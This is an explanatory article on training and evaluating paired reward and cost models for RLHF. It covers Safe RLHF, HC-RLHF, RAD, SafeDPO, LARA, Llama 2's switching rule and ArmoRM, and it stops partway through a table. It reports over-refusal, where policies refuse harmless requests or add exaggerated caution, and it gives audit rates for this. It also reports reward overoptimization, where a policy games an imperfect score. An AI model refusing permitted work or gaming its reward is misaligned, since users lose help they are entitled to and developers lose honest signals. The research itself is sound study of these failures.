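# How to evaluate reward and cost models that were built to work together

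## Reward models, cost models and how they are scored

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its replies. Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, but most people can say which of two replies they like better. Developers therefore collect many of these choices and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, which is higher for better replies. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

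Some projects score replies with two models. The reward model rates only helpfulness, and the cost model rates harm, with a higher number for a more harmful reply. Developers combine the two numbers during training, so neither model alone determines what the policy learns.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The training data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two replies and a record of which reply a person chose. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with models at the AI company Anthropic. At each turn, the worker saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. The first batch contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons.

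The next step is to fit the reward model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual method, which is to take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number. Training then adjusts both the model and the added layer until the chosen replies tend to get higher numbers than the rejected ones.

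Last comes the policy. It writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

training reward = reward model's score − β × drift from the starting model

The drift term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's word probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. β sets the penalty for a given amount of drift. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on a limited range of replies, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's replies move outside that range. The penalty's importance varies in practice. Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001 and suspected that they could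 have done without the penalty.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To fit a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of them start from one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

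where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator really made:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

For example, an annotator compares two replies to a prompt about removing a wine stain and chooses reply A, which gives clear steps, over reply B, which is vague. If the half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.3, the difference is 1.2. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 0.77, and the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. If the scores were reversed, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice would be about 0.23 and the loss about 1.46.

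| Score of chosen reply minus score of rejected reply | Predicted probability of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1.2 | 0.23 | 1.46 |

Training pushes the two scores apart, hard when the order is wrong and gently when it is already right by a wide margin.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would give the same probability and the same loss as 1.5 and 0.3, so a score of 1.5 on its own does not show whether a reply is good. This is harmless when the score only ranks replies to one prompt, but it becomes a problem when a developer wants to compare the score with a fixed limit.

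### Pairwise accuracy

The standard test of a reward model, like its training, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark RewardBench, uses pairs in which people have verified that one reply is better. The reward model scores each reply separately, and the pair counts as a win if the better reply gets the higher score. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that are wins. Random scoring would put the better reply on top in half the pairs, so chance accuracy is 50%.

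The measure doesn't account for the size of the margin. In the wine-stain example, 1.5 against 0.3 counts as a win, and 0.31 against 0.30 would count just as much.

A score of 100% is not always possible either. Suppose that for every pair in a test set, 65% of people would choose reply A, and each label comes from one person picked at random. A model that always ranked A first would match the majority every time but still score about 65%. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for several older test sets at between 60 and 70%, because the annotators disagreed. A result of 68% can therefore be close to the best possible on one test and mediocre on another.

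A scorer with 50% accuracy has learned nothing relevant to the test, whereas one with 20% accuracy has learned a good deal but ranks most pairs in the reverse of the labelled order. Reward models do score this low when the test rewards a different quality from the one in their training data.

### When the more helpful reply is the more harmful one

For most prompts, helpfulness and harmlessness do not conflict. A clear answer about a wine stain, for example, is both helpful and harmless. Harmful requests are different. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One reply refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other answers the question fully and in good order. The second reply is more helpful as a response to the request, but the refusal is safer, so ranking the replies by helpfulness gives the opposite order from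 ranking them by harmlessness.

Bai and colleagues tested how well reward models trained on helpfulness data predict harmlessness judgements, and vice versa. In addition to the helpfulness conversations, they collected conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and marked the more harmful of two replies. They trained reward models on blends of the two kinds of data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of ten percentage points, with 42,000 comparisons in every blend. The models trained on only one kind scored far below chance on the other. For example, the reward model trained only on helpfulness data systematically gave the higher score to the reply that crowdworkers had marked as more harmful.

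Some of that reversal comes from how Anthropic collected the data. The second set consisted of attacks, so it contained many prompts on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and the result does not mean that they conflict in everyday use. The same experiments showed that one model can learn both, since reward models trained on a blend did well on both tests. The exact blend mattered less for larger models. When the researchers multiplied the weight of the harmlessness data in training by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by only 1.5% for the largest, with 52 billion. The conflict therefore does not require two scorers, and Anthropic itself trained a single model on the mixture after collecting the two kinds of judgment separately.

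### Why developers collect two judgments

The first reason to go further and keep the judgments of help and harm separate is that annotators weigh the two differently. To say which of the two serial-killer replies is better overall, an annotator must first decide how much harm outweighs how much help. Two careful people can agree on which reply is fuller and which is safer and still give different overall answers. The label records only the overall choice, so a model trained on such labels has to infer how to weigh help against harm from many inconsistent choices.

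Dai and colleagues at Peking University had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The annotators first checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the replies to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For comparison, the researchers had annotators give a single overall preference on replies from the first round of the project. Agreement between annotators was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% for the overall preference.

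The gain is modest, about seven points on one question and five on the other, and it comes from one team of 70 annotators at one contractor. Even with separate questions, annotators disagreed on roughly three pairs in ten. In early consultations, the researchers found that crowdworkers could have difficulty with the idea of judging helpfulness as if harm did not exist, and they wrote two guides to explain it.

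The same paper also reports that when the researchers inspected a sample of the labels, they agreed with the annotators at least 90% of the time under the two-question scheme and less than 80% under the single question. This difference is more striking than the one in agreement between annotators, but it is weaker evidence. The project accepted a batch of labels only if the researchers' agreement with the annotators reached 90%, so the higher number is partly due to the acceptance rule.

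The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm judgments. They then trained the policy to maximize reward while keeping harm within a limit.

### Best-of-N, overoptimization and over-refusal

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a scoring model. The policy writes N replies to a prompt, the scoring model rates each one, and the user gets the reply with the highest score. If four replies score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. Lambert stresses that this does not change the policy. Researchers can therefore use Best-of-N to see what a scoring model selects for without doing a training run.

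Overoptimization happens when training against an imperfect score keeps raising that score while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning the score, but the score is a flawed measure of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized against those. The large model's score rose at first and later declined, with both reinforcement learning and Best-of-N. In their runs, the drift penalty helped no more than stopping the training earlier would have, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

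More preference data postpones the decline, but each further delay takes much more data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the drift a reward model can usefully support grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind it. Ten times as much data therefore adds the same amount of usable drift whether a developer goes from 3,000 comparisons to 30,000 or from 30,000 to 300,000.

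Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it contains an alarming word. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. Scoring can cause over-refusal, because a flat refusal earns a very good harmlessness score and is easy to learn. Bai and colleagues found that many of their early policies responded to any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, for instance by recommending therapy to users who had expressed slight displeasure. They concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough.

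Such refusals have become less prominent since 2023, according to Lambert, but they have not gone away. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 language models, found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. These rates had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful requests (r = −0.032). Developers can therefore infer almost nothing about how a policy treats harmless requests from the fact that it refuses dangerous ones, and have to test both.

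The same difficulty arises one step earlier, with the models that do the scoring. A reward model trained only on helpfulness should score the full answer in the serial-killer pair above the refusal, since its training labels rank them in that order. A general benchmark that lists the refusal as the better reply will count this as an error. But in the reward model's own pipeline, the cost model is meant to score the full answer as harmful, and the policy learns from both scores. It is therefore unclear what a test of only one of the two models shows.

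## Training for the highest reward under a limit on harm

Most pipelines that pair a reward model with a cost model descend from Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains the policy to maximize reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. Such a limit only makes sense if cost scores have a fixed meaning, which scores learned from comparisons alone lack. Safe RLHF therefore trains the cost model with a different loss from the reward model's.

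### The two losses

Both scoring models start from LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, taking the more helpful reply as the chosen one.

The cost model C learns from the harm rankings of the same replies. The "winner" of a pair is now the more harmful reply, because a higher cost stands for more harm. Each reply also has a safe or unsafe label from the annotators, which enters the loss as a sign s: +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a harmless one. The cost loss adds two terms for these labels:

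cost loss = −log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ × C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ × C(y₂))

where y₁ is the more harmful reply and y₂ the less harmful one. The first term ranks the pair. The other two are small when harmful replies have a positive cost and harmless replies a negative one.

Suppose y₁ is harmful with a cost of 2 and y₂ is harmless with a cost of −1. The ranking term is 0.05, the label terms are 0.13 and 0.31, and the total is 0.49. If both costs were three points higher, at 5 and 2, the ranking term would still be 0.05, but the label terms would raise the total to 2.18 because the harmless reply's cost would now be on the wrong side of zero.

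Dai and colleagues justify the label terms with an imagined reply, y₀, that lies exactly on the border between safe and harmful and has a cost of zero. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a reply y is more harmful than y₀ is

σ(C(y) − C(y₀)) = σ(C(y) − 0) = σ(C(y))

An unsafe label then counts as a judgment that y is more harmful than y₀, and a safe label as a judgment that it is less harmful. Nobody has to write y₀, because the labels already record the result of every such comparison. Since y₀ has a cost of zero for every prompt, the zero point is meant to be the same for a question about weapons and a question about taxes. An ordinary ranking loss can't provide a shared zero point because it never compares replies to different prompts.

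### From a limit on every reply to a limit on the average

The problem that the researchers wanted to solve was strict:

maximize the average of R(y), subject to C(y) ≤ 0 for every reply y

Reinforcement learning offers no easy way to guarantee something about every reply a policy might write. Dai and colleagues replaced the strict limit with one on the average:

maximize the average of R(y), subject to (average of C(y)) + d ≤ 0

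The offset d controls how strict the limit is. With d = 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower. The first round of training used d = 0, and the second and third used d = 3.

Under the relaxation, a model can satisfy the limit on average cost while still giving some harmful replies. For example, nine refusals with a cost of −4 and one detailed answer with a cost of +20 have an average cost of −1.6, which satisfies a limit of zero. The amount of harm the limit allows therefore depends on how widely the cost model spreads its scores, as well as on which replies it scores above zero.

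To train under the limit, the researchers used a standard technique for constrained problems, the Lagrangian method. Let J_R be the average reward and J_C the average cost plus d. The constrained problem becomes

min over the policy, max over λ ≥ 0, of [−J_R + λ × J_C]

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets the size of the penalty for harm. The policy learns from the combined score R − λC, so each unit of cost takes away λ units of reward. λ rises when the average cost is over the limit, meaning J_C is positive. It falls when the policy is within the limit, so helpfulness counts for more.

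The researchers divided the combined score by 1 + λ so that a large weight on harm would not also make every update larger. They also put half of the penalty for drifting from the starting model into the reward and half into the cost, so that after the division the penalty has the same weight whatever λ is.

### Three updates of λ

The policy and λ take turns. After a policy update, the training program estimates J_C from a moving average of recent costs and applies the rule

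ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × J_C

where α is a step size. Working with the logarithm means that λ can never become negative. The table below starts from the settings of the third round (λ = 1, α = 0.04, d = 3). The average costs are invented.

| Update | Average cost | J_C (average cost + 3) | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
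| 3 | −5 | −2 | 1.35 | 1.21 |

In the second row, the average cost is already on the safe side of zero, but λ still rises because the limit is −3.

Small changes in λ can reverse the ranking of two replies. Say a full answer to a dangerous question has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 1.5 and a cost of −1. At λ = 1, the full answer scores higher, 3.0 to 2.5. After the first update raises λ to 1.22, the refusal scores higher, 2.72 to 2.56. The update changes neither scoring model, so a test of either one alone would give the same result before and after.

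### What happened to the policy

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned on 52,000 examples of following instructions, and trained it in three rounds. In each round they sampled three to six replies per prompt, had annotators judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the latest policy and added the prompts that had worked. When one of these prompts asked for the ideal murder weapon, the first-round policy recommended a small concealed knife in the middle of refusing to answer.

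Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's replies on the evaluation set to be harmful, and 2.45% after three rounds of training. The researchers also had people and GPT-4 compare replies from the different models, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. By human judgment, the final policy gained 363.86 points on helpfulness and 237.98 on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, leads of this size correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. GPT-4's judgments gave gains of 244.91 and 268.31.

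These results are from 2023 and cover single-turn conversations with a small model. People wrote many of the evaluation prompts to draw out harmful replies, so the 53% does not describe ordinary use, and a model that fails on half of the prompts has a lot of room to improve. The gains also come from the whole procedure, including three batches of fresh data and two rounds of attacks, so the constraint's own contribution can be seen only in the smaller comparisons in the same paper.

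In the most direct of these, the researchers replaced the moving λ with a fixed weight ν and trained policies on R − νC, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared the resulting policies with Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of Safe RLHF. This is decent evidence that a developer is unlikely to guess the right weight, but the researchers tried nothing between 2 and 5, and a fixed weight in that range might have done as well as Safe RLHF.

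Another comparison tested the cost loss by using the raw output of a plain safe/unsafe classifier as the cost. Harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF, probably because a classifier is trained only to put replies on the correct side of the border. This training does little to make it score a gravely harmful reply above a mildly harmful one, so a policy that moves from the first to the second may see hardly any drop in cost.

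The paper does not report the opposite test, in which the cost model learns from rankings alone and λ still adapts. Dai and colleagues argued that without the classification ability, the method would have no basis for updating λ and would fall back to a fixed weight. Later work still trained cost models on rankings alone.

### A limit with a margin for error

The average cost in Safe RLHF is an estimate from a sample of replies, and a policy that meets the limit on the sample may break it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, proposed a method called HC-RLHF that builds in a margin. It has two steps. During training, the limit applies to a pessimistic estimate:

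average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

where τ is the limit and K grows with the confidence that the developer asks for. The finished policy then takes a safety test on prompts that the training did not use. The test computes an upper bound on the true average cost, and if the bound is over the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" in place of a policy.

With 4,000 test replies, the number in the paper, and an invented standard deviation of 6, the margin at 90% confidence is about 0.12. If the limit is zero, a policy with an average cost of −0.3 passes, but one with an average cost of −0.1 fails because adding the margin brings it above zero.

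HC-RLHF returned no unsafe policy in 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The method allows a failure rate of 10%. If that were the true rate, 30 trials would all be safe only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. The researchers also tested a range of limits on a three-billion-parameter model, with one run for each. HC-RLHF and the comparison method both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

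All of these verdicts come from the cost model, and so does the guarantee that the average *cost* is probably under the limit. If the cost model misses some kind of harm, the guarantee still holds while the policy does that harm. HC-RLHF therefore relies more on its cost model than Safe RLHF does, because it attaches a probability to the cost model's average. Yet Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs on rankings alone and dropped the label terms. Nothing in that loss ties a cost of zero to the border between safe and harmful, but they still treat replies with costs above zero as harmful. Somewhat reassuringly, an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated HC-RLHF's replies less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties.

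### A limit on the whole distribution of costs

Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF both limit a policy's average cost, and greater certainty about that average doesn't show how much the cost varies between replies. Every reply from one policy might have a cost of −1, while another policy produces nine replies with a cost of −3 and a tenth with a cost of +17. Both policies average −1, but the second is much worse when the concern is rare but serious harm.

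Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, designed a constraint that can take the difference into account. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), sorts the costs of the trained policy's replies from lowest to highest, does the same for the starting model, and compares the two lists position by position: lowest with lowest, median with median, highest with highest. At each position where the trained policy has the lower cost, RAD counts the gap. The average of these gaps must reach a target κ, which the researchers set at 10:

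∫ w(q) × max(Q_start(q) − Q_policy(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the cost at position q in the sorted list, with q running from 0 to 1, and w(q) is a weight. With equal weights, the constraint is similar to a limit on the average cost. A developer who worries about rare disasters can put all the weight on the replies with the highest costs.

The formula ignores positions where the trained policy is worse than the starting model, so in principle a policy could reach the target by making mild replies milder while its worst replies got worse. The mathematical guarantee of lower risk applies in full only if the trained policy is no worse at any position, which Chittepu and colleagues say is typical near the end of training.

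In experiments with a three-billion-parameter model, the cost model classed 93% of Safe RLHF's replies as safe, compared with 88% to 97% for seven versions of RAD with different weights. The version that concentrated on the highest-cost replies did best, and two of the seven did worse than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, five of the seven versions beat Safe RLHF on harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Some of the margins were small. The version with the highest share of safe replies won 28.6% of its comparisons, lost 24.9% and tied the rest. Giving more weight to the worst replies seems to help a little, but switching to comparing distributions does not help by itself.

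Unusually, RAD's constraint doesn't require the cost model to have a correct zero point, because adding the same amount to every cost leaves the gaps between the two sorted lists unchanged. It does require costs to be comparable across prompts, because the lists mix replies to all of them, and κ is in the cost model's own units. When most of the weight falls on the worst replies, the cost model must also be accurate for those replies, which become rarer as the policy improves.

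### A fixed penalty and a classifier for a cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) objects to the moving λ, arguing that constant adjustment makes training unstable and satisfies the limit only on average over the run. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers some independent support for the claim about instability. It applied the same min-max design to models that take both images and text, found training highly unstable and hard to diagnose, and added a bound on the cost budget to stabilize it.

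Pandit and colleagues keep λ fixed and charge for cost only when the average is over the limit:

maximize J_R − λ × max(J_C, 0)

While the average cost is within the limit, the penalty is zero and the policy learns from reward alone. In Safe RLHF, by contrast, λ stays positive, so the policy still gains a little from making safe replies even safer. The method's name can be misleading, because the penalty depends on the average cost and does not certify any single reply.

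The "certifiable" part is a theorem about the best possible policy under this objective. If no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value and λ is at least R_max/ε, that policy exceeds the cost limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that obeys the limit. With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.5, λ would have to be at least 20. Training may not find the best policy, and in their experiments the researchers picked a moderate λ by trial instead of calculating it from R_max.

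Their second change is to make the cost model a safe/unsafe classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, trained on 2,500 labelled replies and no rankings. One of their two reasons for abandoning the loss of Dai and colleagues is that k replies to a prompt produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. With enough replies, they argue, the comparisons could push a safe reply's cost above zero merely because other replies are even safer. But Dai and colleagues' loss counts both replies' labels again in every pair, so near zero, a safe reply's label pulls its cost down at least as hard as a comparison with a safer reply pushes it up. The objection therefore applies mainly to a cost loss that counts each label once.

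Safe RLHF's cost model seems to react to alarming words. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply says that nobody can realistically do it without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model scored this reply 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while the newer classifier scored it 0.05. Out of 1,000 replies from a Safe RLHF policy, the cost model marked only 94 as safe and the classifier marked 786. Human experts agreed with about 91% of the "safe" verdicts from each, so the cost model failed to recognize hundreds of safe replies. A misplaced zero point, the threshold between safe and unsafe, would produce the same pattern and may be part of the cause.

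On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the new method's replies to Safe RLHF's in 59.5% of comparisons for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness, with ties counting as half. This seems to contradict the 2023 finding that a plain classifier makes a poor cost model, but the two experiments used different classifiers. Pandit and colleagues also changed the penalty along with the cost model, so the comparison with Safe RLHF cannot show which change mattered. For their method to work, the cost model's average output has to represent average risk, so an output of 0.3 should mean about the same amount of risk for any prompt.

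### Training without a separate scorer

SafeDPO needs neither a cost model nor a reward model. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs by making the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely, relative to the starting model. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed that under mild assumptions the best policy for the original safety problem has an exact formula, and they used it to derive a loss for direct training.

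In practice, SafeDPO works mainly by editing the preference data. If annotators preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, it swaps the two. In the serial-killer pair, the full answer was judged more helpful, but it is labeled unsafe and the refusal is labeled safe, so the policy learns to prefer the refusal. SafeDPO also adds a margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, which pushes the two further apart. According to *BSO* (2026), a paper on a related approach, this margin is a heuristic and does not follow from the objective.

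The method has no adjustable penalty for harm. It always ranks a safe reply above an unsafe one, however helpful the unsafe one is, and Kim and colleagues report in their conference poster that this gives nearly 100% safety but makes the policy more conservative. The method depends on accurate safe/unsafe labels where other methods depend on an accurate cost model, because a wrong label can reverse the order of a training pair. With no separate reward or cost model to test, an evaluation can examine the labels, the policy's replies or the policy's implicit reward. The implicit reward is the logarithm of the probability ratio obtained by dividing the policy's probability of giving a reply by the starting model's probability of giving it. Benchmarks such as RewardBench can rank replies by this number, which combines help and harm in a single score because the safety labels have already reordered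 the training pairs.

### Choosing λ after training

All the methods so far change the policy's weights. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA) leaves the weights unchanged and applies the trade-off when the model writes a reply (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, July 2026).

The method rests on a known result about training with a drift penalty. For any fixed λ, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each reply y by

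exp((R(y) − λC(y)) / β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As λ rises, the average cost of this ideal policy can only fall or stay the same. A developer can therefore sample several replies to each of a small set of prompts, score them once, and run a binary search for the λ at which the average cost equals the budget. After that, Best-of-N picks the reply with the highest R − λC. For a Llama model with three billion parameters, the search gave λ = 0.6. In the experiments, smaller values broke the limit, while larger ones met it with a needless loss of helpfulness.

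If the two scoring models do not change and some policy can stay strictly within the limit, the best policy under the limit is also the best policy for one particular fixed weight. Updating λ during training is a way to find that weight, which a coarse grid like the seven fixed weights of 2023 can easily miss.

LARA requires scores with upper and lower bounds, and a cost model whose average score can be compared with the budget on new prompts as well as on the calibration set. Chittepu and colleagues again trained the cost model on rankings alone, so the budget is not inherently tied to the point where a reply becomes harmful. The calibrated λ is specific to one pair of reward and cost models, so a developer who replaces either model has to run the search again. This λ is only a heuristic for methods that steer the text word by word instead of choosing among complete replies.

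On 1,024 test prompts, with the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project as judges, LARA with Best-of-N was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Safe RLHF still had the best trade-off of all the methods. GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe RLHF first, but its ratings of the Best-of-N replies hardly changed with λ, even when λ was zero and harm carried no penalty. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o-mini may have been rating general quality twice, because its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the two scoring models. That is plausible, but part of the improvement may also appear only when the judges are scoring models that learned from similar data to the ones that picked the replies.

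## Weighted sums, gates and reward models with several outputs

Safe RLHF and methods based on it adjust the weight on harm to keep a policy's costs within a limit. Many developers set no such limit and instead combine the scores with a formula fixed before the policy's training starts. The formula may switch between two scores, add them with weights or multiply them.

Most of the formulas below use the same example reply, with invented scores. A user asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The reply answers correctly, but it is too long and describes the resulting gases in more detail than a worried parent would need, so it is very helpful and somewhat unsafe.

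### Switching between two models

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open-weight language models, describes one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Unlike Anthropic a year earlier, Meta used separate models because it can be hard to train a single model to assess both well.

The helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons, and a tenth of the safety model's data came from helpfulness comparisons. Including these helpfulness comparisons improved the safety model's accuracy on pairs in which both replies were safe.

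Both models give scores between 0 and 1. Meta also tagged the prompts in its dataset that might draw out unsafe replies, and used this rule:

combined score = safety score, if the prompt has a risk tag or the safety score is below 0.15

combined score = helpfulness score, in all other cases

Meta then took the logit of the combined score, ln(p / (1 − p)), which maps scores between 0 and 1 onto all real numbers. Meta also rescaled the results to balance them against the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

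Suppose the reply about cleaning products has a helpfulness score of 0.80 and a safety score of 0.30. If the prompt has no tag, the combined score is 0.80 (a logit of 1.39). If it has a tag, the combined score is 0.30 (a logit of −0.85), and the helpfulness score has no effect.

On untagged prompts, the safety score has no effect until it falls below 0.15, where it replaces the helpfulness score entirely. Lowering the example reply's safety score from 0.90 to 0.16 therefore leaves its combined score unchanged, but lowering it further to 0.14 reduces the logit of the combined score by 3.2. The rule can also produce odd rankings, since an unsafe reply with a combined score of 0.14 ranks above a safe but useless one with a helpfulness score of 0.05.

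Meta reports that the 0.15 threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on its safety test set, so 89% of the replies that scored below it were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe replies scored above it. The tags have to make up for these misses. If a harmful request has no tag and the safety model scores a full answer at 0.20, the policy learns from the helpfulness score alone, which may well be high.

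A threshold of 0.15 also requires that score to mean roughly the same thing for every prompt, even though both models learned from comparisons. Meta compared the scores with three annotators' ratings on a seven-point scale and found the scores well calibrated overall, but this is weaker evidence about the narrow range around 0.15.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes a simpler switch. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. Each general prompt in the policy's training data belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only that set's model scores the replies. The reply about cleaning products would get either a helpfulness score or a safety score, depending on which set its prompt was in. DeepSeek's method has no check like Meta's 0.15 threshold,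 so the safety model can't penalize a harmful reply to a prompt in the helpfulness set.

### Nineteen heads and a gate

A developer can also train one reward model with several heads. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, which has 19 heads for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity. They wanted to see why a reply scored well. If 60% of a score came from length, for example, a developer could notice and correct this.

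The heads learn from ratings instead of comparisons. Training reduces the squared difference between each head's prediction and the rating for its attribute. Ratings contain information that preference pairs lose, since replies rated 1 and 5 produce the same preference as replies rated 2 and 3.

Most of the heads turned out to give higher scores to wordier replies. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting part of the verbosity score from every other head:

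adjusted score = head's score − c × verbosity score

The researchers chose a separate c for each head so that the adjusted score had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a large set of rated replies. The correction holds on average for that dataset, so a head may still favour long replies to other kinds of prompts.

A small network called a gate then reads the prompt and gives each head a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1:

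combined score = sum over heads of (gate's weight for this prompt × adjusted score)

Safety is meant to count for a lot when a prompt could easily lead to a harmful reply, and for little when the user needs help with mathematics.

Suppose the reply about cleaning products scores 0.80 for helpfulness, 0.90 for correctness and 0.30 for safety, with a verbosity score of 0.50. If c is 0.4 for helpfulness and correctness and 0.2 for safety, subtracting c times the verbosity score gives adjusted scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.20. For a routine question, the gate might produce weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which give a combined score of 0.60. For a risky question, it might produce weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which give a combined score of 0.29.

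The gate takes only the prompt as input, so unlike Llama 2's threshold, it can't put more weight on safety when a particular reply looks dangerous. If the prompt looks innocent, the gate gives the safety head a small weight, which limits the penalty for a harmful reply.

The researchers trained the gate last, with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten sets of preference pairs, and left the heads unchanged. The gate learned whatever weights best predicted people's overall choices, given these heads and their errors. A low weight can therefore mean either that an attribute matters little for a prompt or that the head measures it badly.

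On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on. Some of this gain may come from the extra ratings and preference pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

ArmoRM's scores are also on an unusual scale. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying how reward models work internally, compared ArmoRM with a Skywork reward model that has a single output. Skywork's scores were on a scale of 4 to 10 units and ArmoRM's on a scale of 0.02 to 0.10. If a developer added the two scores without rescaling them, Skywork's would determine the result of nearly every comparison.

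### Fixed weights and where they came from

NVIDIA used a simpler design in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), with five heads and the same weights for every prompt. At least three annotators rated each of about 21,000 replies from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA used the ratings to train two reward models, with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters.

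They give two reasons for training on ratings. Predicted ratings are meant to be comparable across prompts, unlike scores from a ranking loss, and a separate verbosity head should help the model tell length from quality. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), which covers the larger model, also reports that rating several attributes was better at separating real helpfulness from length.

For users who want a single score, NVIDIA recommends one set of weights in the model card for *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM* and another in the card for the larger model. Wang, Dong and colleagues used a third set when they trained policies with the 70B model. The table applies all three sets to the reply about cleaning products.

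| Attribute | Example rating | 340B weight | 70B weight | 70B weight in policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
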